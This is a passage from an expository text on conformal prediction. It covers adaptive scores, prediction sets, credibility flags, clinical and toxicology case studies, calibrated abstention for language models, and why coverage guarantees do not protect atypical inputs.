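The noise estimate comes from quantile regression on the errors of the ensemble's prediction, and the spread comes from refitting the best model on 100 resampled training sets. The method tries many ratios of γ₂ to γ₁, calibrates the interval for each, and keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile penalty on held-out data. Suppose two patients both have a noise estimate of 2, but their ensemble spreads are 0.2 and 1.5. If γ₁, which multiplies the noise, is 1 and γ₂, which multiplies the spread, is 2, their intervals have half-widths of 2.4 and 5. Intervals based on noise alone would have the same width for both patients.

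On 17 real data sets, the combined intervals were on average 28.2% and 17.4% narrower than those from the two components calibrated separately. In the main experiments, Azizi and colleagues used the same held-out cases to choose the ratio and set the multipliers, which weakens the coverage guarantee. They also ran a version that splits these cases in two for a stronger guarantee.

### Calibrating each group separately

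Another way to vary the width is to keep the score and change q. Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, sorts the calibration cases into non-overlapping groups and computes a separate q for each. If 40 of 1,000 calibration patients are under 25, their q is the 37th smallest of their own 40 scores, however well the model does on everyone else. The coverage guarantee then holds within each group, which rules out the failure described in the first section, where a method had 95% coverage overall and none for the young.

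Small groups have the same problem as small calibration sets. With fewer than nine cases, a group's 90% interval is infinite. This can be useful. If the clinic defines "under 18" as a group and has no calibration cases in it, the 17-year-old gets an infinite interval, which marks her as unusual. If the youngest group is "under 25", her interval uses the q of patients aged 18 to 24 and doesn't mark her as unusual. The warning therefore depends on the clinic choosing the right age cutoff in advance.

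The groups can also be defined by the model's outputs. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) examined where label sets miss the true label on several large image collections. When the model's top label was wrong, the sets included the true label less often as the model's confidence rose. Rescaling the probabilities to correct average overconfidence did not remove this pattern. So the sets fail most often when the model is confidently wrong, which is also when a small set is most misleading.

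Nobody knows in advance which predicted labels are wrong, so Kaur and colleagues use the trust score as a substitute. It divides the distance from the input to the nearest training case of any other label by the distance to the nearest training case of the predicted label. A low score means that the input looks more like another label than the predicted one. Calibrating for confidence and trust score together reduced the differences in coverage on four image collections. It also improved coverage across skin types in a set of clinical skin photographs, without using any information on skin type. But because the trust score is a ratio, an input that is equally far from all the training cases scores about 1, whether that distance is small or large. Kaur and colleagues also cite a 2023 method that uses an estimate of the data's density to group inputs by how atypical they are, which is the information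 needed in the 17-year-old's case.

### Giving nearby cases more weight

Fixed groups treat a patient of 24 and one of 26 as unrelated. Guan (2019), in *Conformal prediction with localization*, centres the group on the new input instead:

1. Give each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close its input is to the new one. For example, the 100 nearest cases get 1 and the rest get 0.
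2. Add the new case itself with weight 1 and an infinite score, since its true score is unknown.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, go through the scores from smallest to largest, and let q be the score at which the accumulated weight reaches a chosen level.
4. Keep every outcome whose score is at most q.

Setting the level to 90% does not guarantee 90% coverage. Guan shows this with an example that has three possible inputs. For a 90% target, the inputs −1 and 1 each have probability 1/11 and the input 0 has probability 9/11. The model is exactly right at 0. At −1 and 1, its error is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 2. If cases within a distance of 1.5 count as neighbours, 90% of the neighbours of input 1 are cases at 0 with a score of zero. In a large sample, q is therefore zero at input 1 and the interval almost always misses. The same happens at −1, so overall coverage is 9/11,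 or 82%.

Guan corrects this by also computing a local q around every calibration case and raising the level until at least 90% of all cases have scores within their own local q. In this example the level rises to 94.5%. The half-width becomes 0.9 at −1 and 1, and 1.4 at 0, because the neighbourhood of 0 includes both noisy inputs. The correction brings overall coverage back to 90%, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen neighbourhood. Coverage is only 45% at the noisy inputs, and the widest interval is at 0, where the model is never wrong. A radius below 1 would have separated the three inputs and given each the right width.

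The choice of neighbourhood also affects the interval where calibration cases are scarce. At a level of 90%, the infinite score from step 2 makes q infinite whenever the neighbours' weights add up to less than 9, just as plain split conformal prediction needs at least nine cases for a finite interval. With a fixed radius, an input without neighbours therefore gets an infinite interval, whereas with the 100 nearest cases it gets a finite one even if all 100 are far away. Guan adds that distances are hard to use when the input has many variables, and suggests finding a few combinations of the variables and measuring distance in those.

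### Adding up sorted probabilities

In classification, a score of one minus the label's probability gave an empty set for the patient with four nearly equal diagnoses. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, identify the problem as the score's single cut-off, which treats inputs with one dominant label the same as inputs with many plausible labels.

Their method, adaptive prediction sets (APS), sorts the labels from most to least probable. The score of a label is the sum of the probabilities down to and including that label. If q is 0.95, the three patients from the earlier example get these sets:

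| Probabilities | Running sums | Labels kept with a cut-off of 0.3 | Labels kept by APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.9, 0.96, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.85, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.54, 0.78, 1 | 0 | 3 |

The most ambiguous patient now has the largest set. A patient whose top label has a probability of 0.97 would get an empty set under this rule. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore always include the next label, while Romano and colleagues decide at random whether to include the last one.

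If the model's probabilities were exactly right, APS would have the correct coverage at every input. Romano and colleagues confirmed this in simulations using the true probabilities, where the older methods' coverage was clearly too low for some groups of inputs. APS's coverage was still close to the target when a support vector machine estimated the probabilities.

APS depends on all the probabilities, including hundreds of tiny ones whose order is mostly chance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With one network, the 90% sets held 19.7 labels on average. Giving every photograph the same two or three top labels reached the same coverage with an average of 2.42. Their regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty for labels far down the list:

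score = running sum + λ × (rank − k), with the penalty only for ranks above k

With k = 5 and λ = 0.01, RAPS adds 0.2 to the score of the label ranked 25th. RAPS reduced the average set to 2.00 labels.

A stronger penalty can undo the adaptation. In another experiment with 20,000 test images, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured coverage by set size. Without a penalty, sets of more than 100 labels contained the true label 97% of the time, and sets of at most one label did so 88% of the time. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, sets of 7 to 10 labels contained it only 71% of the time. With λ = 1, no set had more than five labels, and those with four or five contained the true label 83% of the time. The hardest images then had sets that were too small, while larger sets on easy images kept average coverage up. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest choosing λ so that coverage varies as little as possible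 with set size, which also makes set size more useful as a warning.

### Rescaling scores by an energy

The probabilities in these methods come from a neural network's raw outputs, one number per label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum, which discards their overall level. Raw outputs of 5, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 10, 7 and 6. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, propose to recover the lost level through an energy:

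F(x) = −τ × log(sum over all labels of exp(raw output ÷ τ))

Here τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ = 1, −F(x) is about 5.1 for the first set of outputs and 10.1 for the second. They convert it to a positive scaling factor and multiply the usual score by it:

G(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(−β × F(x)))

new score = G(x) × old score

The constant β controls the shape of the conversion from −F(x) to G(x), and the two are nearly equal when −F(x) is large. Comparing the new score with q is the same as comparing the old score with q ÷ G(x), so each input gets its own threshold. Suppose two inputs both have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, G(x) is 10 for the first and 20 for the second, and q is 15. The APS thresholds are then 1.5 and 0.75, so the prediction set contains all three labels for the first input and one for the second.

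Akhavan Attar and colleagues show two images to which a network gave almost the same top probability, 1.0 and 0.998. The network labeled the first image correctly but ranked the true label of the second 27th. The energy-based score −F(x) was 32.5 for the first image and 14.1 for the second, so it separated them much more clearly than the probabilities did.

For test images of the same kind as the calibration images, the energy changes set sizes little at a 90% target and more at stricter ones. These are the average sizes of APS sets without and with it:

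| Images | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 categories) | 3.17 → 3.16 | 6.91 → 6.49 | 25.79 → 22.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.60 → 1.66 | 3.99 → 3.84 | 39.08 → 32.93 |
| Places365 (scenes, 365 categories) | 7.56 → 7.11 | 14.28 → 12.98 | 46.81 → 40.73 |

Coverage stayed on target in every case. The gain was larger when the network had seen few training examples of some categories. On a version of CIFAR-100 with this imbalance, the average set shrank from 17.2 to 13.3 labels at a 95% target. Set sizes are safest to compare within one paper, since plain APS sets for ImageNet average 1.60 labels here but 12.3 in the 2020 experiments with a network of the same design.

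The gains in set size are better supported than the argument that energy measures familiarity. Akhavan Attar and colleagues prove that energy tracks the input density implied by the network, which may differ from the density of the training data. The standard training penalty depends only on the probabilities, which don't change when the same number is added to all raw outputs, even though the energy does. Training therefore doesn't directly force the energy to be high for unfamiliar inputs, though it may often be.

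### What each method can notice

A method gives wider intervals or larger sets to unfamiliar inputs only if its difficulty signal is higher for them. Calibration can rescale that signal but adds no information about the individual input.

| Method | What it reads from the input | What it can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal with absolute error | Only the prediction | Nothing, as all widths are equal |
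| Error ÷ second model's estimate | Predicted size of the error | Noisy or poorly fitted regions within the data |
| Error ÷ neighbours' average error | Errors of the closest training cases | The same, but not how far away those cases are |
| Error ÷ distance to neighbours | Distance to the closest training cases | Sparse or empty regions, but not noise |
| Error ÷ ensemble spread | Disagreement between models | Regions where the data leave the models free to differ |
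| Conformalized quantile regression | Predicted ends of the interval | Noise, including lopsided noise |
| Quantile regression plus ensemble spread | Predicted noise and disagreement | Noise, and unfamiliarity where the models disagree |
| Group-wise calibration | Membership of a group | Groups with large errors, and unfamiliar inputs if they have their own group |
| Localised calibration | Scores of nearby calibration cases | Local difficulty, and empty regions if the neighbourhood has a fixed radius |
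| One minus the label's probability | Each label's probability | Competing labels, up to the point where none reaches the cut-off |
| APS and RAPS | Sorted probabilities | Ambiguity between labels, less so with a strong penalty |
| Energy-based score | Sorted probabilities and the level of the raw outputs | Ambiguity, and unfamiliar inputs if their raw outputs are low |

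## Using width, set size and credibility as a warning

A difficulty signal changes the width of an interval or the number of labels in a set, but a user still has to decide how much is too much. A flag puts that decision into practice: the system withholds the prediction or sends the case to a person. Conformal methods offer four grounds for raising one:

- The interval is wider than the user can tolerate.
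- The prediction set holds more than one label.
- The prediction set is empty.
- The credibility of the best label, explained below, is low.

The tolerable width of an interval depends on the decision. The doctor who would switch drugs for a fall of less than 10 mmHg can work with an interval of 14 to 30, but not with 8 to 13, which is much narrower but contains 10. Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, make the same point about chemicals that build up in living tissue. A substance counts as bioaccumulative if the logarithm of its bioconcentration factor is above 3. An interval below 3 supports a negative conclusion, and one that contains 3 calls for more testing, whatever its width.

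### Confidence and credibility

In classification, these warnings all come from the conformal p-values. Set size is the number of labels with p-values above α, so it depends on the user's choice of α, while credibility and confidence do not. Credibility is the largest p-value of any label and shows how well the best label fits. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value and shows how strongly the other labels can be rejected.

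Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration cases, and a new patient's p-values are 0.010 for pneumonia, 0.008 for bronchitis and 0.004 for asthma. Only 9 of the 999 calibration patients fit their own diagnosis as badly as this patient fits pneumonia, and the other two diagnoses fit even worse. Confidence is 1 − 0.008 = 99.2%, and credibility is 1%. Software that prints the best label with its confidence would show "pneumonia, 99.2%", even though none of the diagnoses fits the patient.

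| Patient | p-values | Confidence | Credibility | Labels in the 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis fits | 0.620, 0.008, 0.004 | 99.2% | 62% | 1 |
| Two diagnoses fit | 0.620, 0.550, 0.004 | 45% | 62% | 2 |
| No diagnosis fits | 0.010, 0.008, 0.004 | 99.2% | 1% | 0 |

At error level α, the prediction set has more than one label exactly when confidence is below 1 − α, and it is empty exactly when credibility is at most α. A user who has both numbers can therefore tell, for any α, whether the set would be flagged as empty or as having more than one label.

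False alarms from empty sets are also limited. An empty set always misses the true label, and for exchangeable cases a set misses it with probability at most α. So at a 90% target, an ordinary patient has at most a 10% chance of getting an empty set. There is no such limit on how many atypical patients get a non-empty set. If the score is one minus the label's probability, credibility is low only when the model gives no label a high probability. So a patient unlike anyone in the training data can still get a high-credibility prediction, for example "pneumonia" with probability 0.99.

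### Two labels allow only one kind of warning

Many medical questions have two answers, such as cancer or no cancer. If both answers use the same score and a single cut-off, the method can flag cases with empty sets or with sets containing both answers, but it cannot produce both kinds of flag.

Suppose the target is 90% and the model is right on 97% of the calibration cases. Its score for the true label is below 0.5 whenever it is right, so the cut-off q is also below 0.5. The set then keeps only labels with a probability above 0.5, which at most one label can have, and inputs on which the model is undecided get an empty set. If the model is right on only 80% of the cases, q is above 0.5, every input keeps at least one label, and the undecided inputs keep both.

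In a two-label problem, the flag falls on inputs whose probabilities are close to 50:50, so it adds no information beyond the top probability. The flag is an empty set when the model's accuracy is above the target and a two-label set when it is below. An empty set is therefore no special sign of an unfamiliar input, and the absence of empty sets doesn't show that all the inputs were familiar.

### Prostate biopsies

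These flags can still work well. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, added prediction sets to a system that looks for cancer in microscope images of prostate biopsies. They trained it on 6,951 biopsies and calibrated on another 837, separately for benign and cancerous tissue, with a 99.9% target. They then tested it separately on biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners and on rare tissue that the system had seldom or never seen, including benign conditions that resemble cancer and unusual forms of cancer.

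| Test | Biopsies | Errors without sets | Flagged (two labels) | Errors left among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tissue | 794 | 14 (2%) | 175 (22%) | 1 |
| Rare tissue | 179 | 44 (25%) | 143 (80%) | 3 |

The system flagged rare tissue almost four times as often as familiar tissue, and the flags removed more than nine in ten of its errors on rare tissue. However, it had correctly diagnosed at least 99 of the 143 flagged biopsies. Of the 108 benign look-alikes, 106 got both labels and the other two got only "cancer", so the system never ruled out cancer in any of them. Olsson and colleagues describe empty sets as a typical sign of an example very different from the training data, but none of the 179 biopsies produced one, as expected with only two labels and a coverage target far above the system's accuracy.

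The rare tissue was also hard for pathologists to diagnose, so the test doesn't show whether the system would flag an unfamiliar image that looks easy to it. The chosen error level was 0.1%, but the system was wrong on three of the 36 rare biopsies it didn't flag (8%), compared with one of 619 familiar ones.

Even for familiar tissue, the data could not support 99.9% confidence. Validly excluding a label at that level requires at least 999 calibration cases in its class, and there were 471 benign and 366 cancerous ones. Olsson and colleagues define the p-value as the share of calibration cases with a more extreme score, without counting the new case, so a label is excluded once it fits worse than all of them. The probability that this happens to a true label is up to 1/472 for benign tissue and 1/367 for cancer. The method can therefore guarantee an error rate of about 0.2% to 0.3%, which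 is still low but two to three times the stated 0.1%.

A change of scanner caused a bigger problem. Olsson and colleagues retrained the system on images from one scanner and tested it on 449 slides scanned on both that machine and a second one, so that only the scanner differed. On the second scanner, the error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every level. A statistical comparison of the new predictions with the calibration cases needed 49 biopsies to detect the problem, and 10 to 12 when the laboratory had changed too. This test is useful to a hospital, but it evaluates the predictions as a group and detects the problem too late for the first patients.

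They also used sets to grade the 354 cancers in the familiar test on a five-step scale. At a 67% target, 10 cancers were flagged by an empty set and 72 by a set with several grades. At an 80% target, 7 had an empty set and 153 had several grades. Raising the target adds a grade to some empty sets and more grades to many sets that had only one, so the number of flags is hard to interpret without the target.

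The sets containing several grades seem to reflect real ambiguity. For 87 other biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently, the sets contained 65% of the specialists' individual votes at the 67% target and 83% at the 80% target. Such sets indicate noise that more training data would not remove, because experts themselves disagree over these biopsies.

The benefit of a flag also depends on who reviews the flagged case. Olsson and colleagues estimated the benefit of human review by assuming, without testing this, that reviewers would diagnose the flagged biopsies as well as expert pathologists do. They cite an error rate of about 2% for pathologists. At that rate, reviewing the 175 flagged biopsies would add three or four errors to the one that the system left, making about five instead of 14. The true total could be higher, because the flagged biopsies are the hard ones and a prediction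 of "benign or cancer" doesn't help the reviewer choose.

### Does width grow with unfamiliarity?

For numerical outcomes, the largest test comes from toxicology. Jeliazkova and colleagues used the models in VEGA, a free platform that predicts properties of chemicals from their structure, without changing them. They trained a second model to predict each model's errors from a list of the molecule's substructures, and used the predicted errors as the difficulty estimate in a normalised score, with a 90% coverage target. VEGA also gives each prediction an applicability-domain index from 0 to 1 for how well the chemical matches the training data. The calibration did not use this index, so it can serve as a separate measure of how familiar the chemical is.

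Across 52 models, the median rank correlation between the index and the interval width was −0.33, where −1 would mean that width always falls as familiarity rises. Correlations for individual models ranged from −0.7 to slightly above zero. Intervals therefore tended to be wider for less familiar structures, but the relationship was loose.

Jeliazkova and colleagues then applied 44 of the models to about 500,000 chemicals from an inventory of the US Environmental Protection Agency. These are the average widths, as a share of the range of outcomes in the training data:

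| Applicability-domain index | Share of predictions | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50.3% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 31.9% | 0.42 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 15.9% | 0.38 |
| Above 0.85 | 1.8% | 0.26 |

They report a rank correlation of −1.00 for this relation, but it compares group averages. Within the lowest group, the standard deviation of the width was 0.27, more than the difference between the lowest and highest averages. Many chemicals unlike the training data must therefore have received narrower intervals than the typical familiar chemical.

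The inventory also can't be used to check whether the intervals widened enough, because Jeliazkova and colleagues treated its chemicals as having no measured outcomes. On VEGA's own data, coverage was 99.2% for chemicals with a high index and 88.8% for those with a low one. Those data include the chemicals the models were trained on, which probably inflates both figures.

Two of their examples show that an interval can be wide for a familiar chemical and narrow for an unfamiliar one. For trifluralin, a weedkiller with an index of 1, the model for liver toxicity predicted 2.09 on a logarithmic scale, with an interval from 0.89 to 3.30, and the measured value was 2.19. For N-nitrosodiethylamine, with an index of 0.4, the model for Henry's law constant (how readily a substance passes from water into air) gave an interval from −5.39 to −4.49, and the measured value was −5.44. A rule that flags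 intervals wider than half the training range would flag the good prediction for trifluralin but not the one for N-nitrosodiethylamine, where the measured value fell just outside the interval.

The label models behaved similarly, with the share of single-label predictions rising from 33% at an index below 0.5 to 65% at a high index. But 43% of the roughly 21 million label predictions had an index below 0.5, so about three million predictions for chemicals unlike the training data still had a single label. Many of these may be right, but set size does not flag any of them for checking.

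*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026) describes software that grades summaries of news articles. A language model answers 16 to 24 yes-or-no questions about a summary, and a second model, built from decision trees, turns the answers into a score from 1 to 5 with a 90% interval. The difficulty estimate was again a prediction of the error. To create unusual inputs, Nguyen and Ghose randomly flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in real sets. The intervals became wider as more answers were flipped. Coverage on unaltered test data was close to 90%.

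The plots show the widening for a single collection of summaries, and coverage can't be checked on the altered answers because they have no true scores. Random flipping is also easy to detect because it produces contradictory combinations of answers. The tree model's only input is the answers, so if a legal contract replaced a news article and happened to produce an ordinary set of answers, its interval would be as narrow as an ordinary article's.

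Șerban, Toader and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Communicating Artery Aneurysm Microsurgery*, modelled the difficulty and outcome of operations on bulges in one artery at the base of the brain, using data from 687 patients at one Bucharest hospital. They treated broad prediction sets and unusual combinations of patient characteristics as reasons for caution and, where needed, for the model to abstain and leave the case to an expert. They concluded that some cases call for more cautious interpretation.

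In such data, an unusual combination alone is a sensible reason for a warning. The aneurysm lay on the middle or far part of the artery in nine of the 687 patients. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases, so a hospital that set a separate cut-off for this group would have no cases left to test it.

### How often the unflagged cases are wrong

A user who acts only on single-label predictions wants to know how often those are right, and coverage doesn't answer that. In a two-label problem a set with both labels can never miss, so all the misses fall on the rest. If there are no empty sets,

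error rate among single labels = share of all sets that miss ÷ share of sets with one label

With 90% coverage and single labels for 80% of patients, 12.5% of the single labels are wrong. If only a third of patients get a single label, 30% of those labels are wrong.

The second situation occurred in a study of intensive care. Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, the clinical notes from a patient's first 24 hours and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the patient was at high risk of dying in hospital. They asked 30 times per patient, each time recording the probabilities of the ten most likely words and adding up those for "yes" and those for "no". The score was one minus the probability of the label. They used half of the 1,354 patients for calibration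 and half for testing, with equal numbers of deaths and survivors and a target coverage of 90%.

The model was right for 53% of the patients, little better than a coin toss, because it predicted death for nearly everyone. Overall coverage was 90.4%, as promised. The details look different:

| Patients | Coverage | Sets with one label | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 99.7% | 45.8% | under 1% |
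| Survived | 81.1% | 20.1% | 94% |
| All | 90.4% | 32.9% | 29% |

The last column follows from the other two. Almost all the single labels were "death", and they were wrong whenever the patient lived. Flagging the two-label sets helped, since 71% of the remaining predictions were right, compared with 53% of all predictions. But a clinician who took a single label as a sign of reliability would still be wrong about three times in ten.

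The rate would be worse in practice, because 19.3% of the patients in the full group of 4,714 admissions died, not half. If the rates in the table held there, 63% of the patients with the single label "death" would survive, and overall coverage would be about 85%. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues also found a cluster of wrong predictions with high credibility, and concluded that conformal prediction may not compensate for a model that is confidently mistaken.

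They suggest calibrating each outcome separately, which would restore 90% coverage for survivors. But the model often gave survival a probability close to zero for patients who lived, so the cut-off for "survived" would have to be so lenient that nearly every patient would have that label in their set. Most sets would then contain both labels, accurately reflecting that the model can't tell the two groups apart.

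### Summaries of all the p-values

Set size at one error level discards most of the information in the p-values. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) tested finer summaries, including the average logarithm of the set size over all error levels from 0 to 1. They had a system reject the most uncertain images first and averaged its accuracy on the remaining images as the rejected share rose from 0 to 90%. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, this average accuracy was 97.8% with the averaged summary, 96.0% with set size at a 99% target and 91.4% with set size at a 90% target. It was 96.7% with the top probability, which involves no conformal step.

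Set size at the usual 90% was thus the worst of these guides. The same thing happened when Chau and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with images from other collections and checked how often each measure ranked the outside image as more uncertain. Set size at a 90% target scored exactly 50% on all four benchmarks, no better than guessing. Every pair tied because every set had the same size. This happens when a model is more accurate than the target and, as in this experiment, the procedure adds the best label to any empty set.

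When preparing the p-values, Chau and colleagues raise the largest one to 1, which fills the empty sets and makes the patient whom no diagnosis fits look the same as the patient whom one diagnosis fits. They point out that this removes the warning and that credibility can be reported separately. The finer summaries also depend on the score. With APS, RAPS and a related score, the top probability was better than every p-value summary at choosing which images to reject in all seven settings they tried.

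The limit is stricter for numerical outcomes. Suppose the score is the absolute error and there are 19 calibration cases. An outcome equal to the prediction has zero error, so its p-value is 1. As the outcome moves away from the prediction in either direction, the p-value drops to 0.95 past the smallest calibration error, then to 0.90, and so on down to 0.05 past the largest. Every patient gets the same 20 values in the same order. With a normalised score, patients A and B from the previous section differ only in how far apart the drops are in mmHg.

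Credibility is therefore always 100%, including for the 17-year-old. Chau and colleagues prove more generally that no fixed summary of these ranks can distinguish one input from another. The result covers absolute and normalised errors, and conformalized quantile regression if its scores can go as low as the lowest calibration score. It doesn't apply to interval width, because width is measured in units of the outcome. Conformal intervals thus have no equivalent of the empty set, and users have to rely on width.

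### Abstention by language models

The intensive-care study could use prediction sets because the model had to answer yes or no. If a language model writes a free answer to a question, there is no list of labels to keep or exclude. One can still calibrate the decision to answer or decline. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues point to conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction that other researchers have applied to language models. It replaces the miss by any loss that can only shrink as the system becomes more cautious. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or declines. The procedure is then:

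1. Collect n questions of the kind the system will meet, let the model answer each, and have a person mark the answers right or wrong.
2. Give every answer a score for how sure the model seems, for example the share of 30 repeated answers that agree with it in meaning.
3. For each possible cut-off, count W, the number of questions with a score at or above the cut-off and a wrong answer.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off for which (W + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is at most α.
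5. Answer a new question if its score reaches the cut-off, and otherwise decline.

Suppose there are 199 questions and α is 0.05. Step 4 then allows at most nine wrong answers, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. If W is 31 at a cut-off of 50% agreement, 16 at 70% and 9 at 90%, the system answers only when at least 90% of the repeated answers agree.

The proof resembles that of split conformal prediction. If the new question's answer were already marked, we could choose the lowest cut-off at which at most 5% of the 200 questions get a wrong answer. Each of the 200 is equally likely to be the new one, so the new question's chance of a wrong answer at that cut-off is at most 5%. The real procedure has no mark for the new answer and counts it as wrong, which is the reason for the "+ 1". Its cut-off is therefore at least as strict.

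The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If it answers 80 of the 199 calibration questions and gets nine wrong, the user sees an error rate of 11%. Coverage and the accuracy of single labels differ in the same way, and the gap grows as the system declines more often.

A score based on agreement between repeated answers is low when the model guesses differently each time, but a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it 30 times out of 30. Calibration limits how often this happens for questions like those in step 1, but not for questions on subjects that step 1 did not include. An invented answer to such a question will pass the cut-off if the model repeats it consistently.

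## Why the coverage guarantee does not protect atypical inputs

Suppose a clinic asks for 90% coverage, but its model handles 2% of patients so badly that their intervals never contain the outcome. If the intervals contain the outcome for 91.8% of the other patients, overall coverage is still 0.98 × 0.918, or about 90%.

Split conformal prediction can produce this result from ordinary data. With 1,000 calibration patients and a 90% target, q is the 901st smallest error. About 20 of the patients are of the kind the model handles badly. If their errors are the largest, q is the error of one of the other 980 patients, and 901 of those 980 (92%) have errors no larger than q. A method with a 90% target leaves out the largest tenth of the errors, and a model often makes its largest errors on the kinds of patient it has seen least.

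The unprotected group can also be large. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a method with a 5% error level that is wrong for 10% of men and for no women. He remarks that both men and women could object to calling 5% the probability of error.

### How much an average can hide

The coverage guarantee limits how many inputs can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. If more than 20% of inputs had coverage below 50%, they alone would push the overall miss rate above the permitted 10%. At δ = 0.1 the bound drops to zero, so a tenth of the inputs may have no coverage.

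Colombo also gives a tighter bound for methods whose coverage varies little from input to input. If the variance of the coverage is 0.01 (a standard deviation of ten percentage points), at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 60% or more, again with α = 0.1. The bound guarantees 98% of inputs a coverage of at least 20%, with no minimum for the remaining 2%.

The variance is also hard to measure. Colombo estimates it from the share of hits among a few nearest neighbours, and reports 0.007 to 0.010 for about 2,000 US communities with a 95% target. The rule for choosing the number of neighbours gives five for this dataset, and with five neighbours, counting noise alone produces a variance of about 0.0095, even if every community has exactly 95% coverage.

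Some methods concentrate their misses on rare inputs. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, give an example in which the input and the outcome are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. The input then carries no information about the outcome, and the best 90% interval is −1.64 to 1.64 for everyone. A conformal method that scores each pair of input and outcome by how rare the pair is will instead approach the smallest region that contains 90% of all pairs. This region is a disc with a radius of 2.15, and the interval for an input is the slice of the disc at that input:

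| Input | Interval | Coverage at that input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.15 to 2.15 | 97% |
| 1 | −1.90 to 1.90 | 94% |
| 2 | −0.78 to 0.78 | 56% |
| 2.5 | Empty | 0% |

The intervals get narrower as the input gets more unusual. For the 3.2% of inputs below −2.15 or above 2.15, the prediction set is empty, which is a visible warning. An input of 2 gives a narrow interval with no such warning, and a user who trusts narrow intervals would trust it more than the interval at 0.

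### Rare patients and new kinds of patient

As long as teenagers remain 2% of the clinic's patients, the coverage guarantee holds on average across all patients. If an adolescent service raises their share to 20%, the guarantee no longer applies, even on average. With no coverage for teenagers and 91.8% for the rest, overall coverage falls to 0.8 × 0.918, or 73%. In a clinic that sees only teenagers, coverage is zero.

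A teenager gets the same interval in both clinics because q comes from the same calibration cases. The doctor cannot tell from the interval whether the stated 90% coverage still holds on average.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

The doctor would prefer a method with 90% coverage for each kind of patient. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2012 that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, and Vovk published a version of their result the same year. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, a method with coverage of at least 1 − α at essentially every input, for every possible distribution, must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability. Every exact value of a continuous measurement has zero probability, so for such inputs the result applies almost everywhere.

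In their 2026 paper on hypothesis testing, Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof. In outline:

1. Choose one exact input x₀, such as a weight and blood pressure specified to unlimited decimal places. The probability that any of the n known cases has exactly this input is zero.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except at x₀, where the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length R.
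3. The known cases have the same distribution in both worlds, so the method's interval at x₀ has the same average length in both.
4. In the second world, the interval at x₀ must contain the outcome with a probability of 90%. To capture an outcome spread evenly over the range, it must fill 90% of the range on average, so its average length is at least 0.9 × R.
5. The average length is therefore at least 0.9 × R in the real world too. Since R can be as large as we like, the average length is infinite.

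The proof also works for a small region instead of one exact weight, as in the proofs by Lei and Wasserman and by Vovk. If one patient in a million falls in the region, a data set of 1,000 patients has at most a 0.1% chance of including one. The method's interval for that region must therefore be about the same whether these patients respond like everyone else or quite differently.

For labels, the result is that each possible label must be in the prediction set with a probability of at least 1 − α, so with 1,000 labels and a 90% target, the average set has at least 900 labels. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that a method could do equally well by ignoring the data and returning every label 90% of the time and no labels the other 10%.

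Vovk notes an exception for inputs that recur exactly. If the record contains only age in whole years, the method can make predictions for a 17-year-old using only the calibration patients who are 17. This gives valid and possibly narrow intervals if there are enough 17-year-olds.

Another way to get coverage at each input is to make assumptions about the data, as with the textbook interval for a straight line. The coverage of Lei and Wasserman's method approaches the target at each input as the data grow, if the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input. But the method relies on nearby patients, and an atypical patient may have few or none.

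### Asking only for groups above a certain size

Barber and colleagues examined a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. The groups can be of any kind and don't have to be specified in advance.

Ordinary conformal prediction meets this requirement if we run it at the stricter level 1 − α × δ. With α = 10% and δ = 2%, that level is 99.8%. If the intervals missed for more than 10% of a group with 2% of the patients, they would miss for more than 0.2% of all patients, which would violate the 99.8% target. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Whatever the data, any method that meets the requirement must produce intervals nearly as long, on average, as the shortest intervals with that stricter average coverage.

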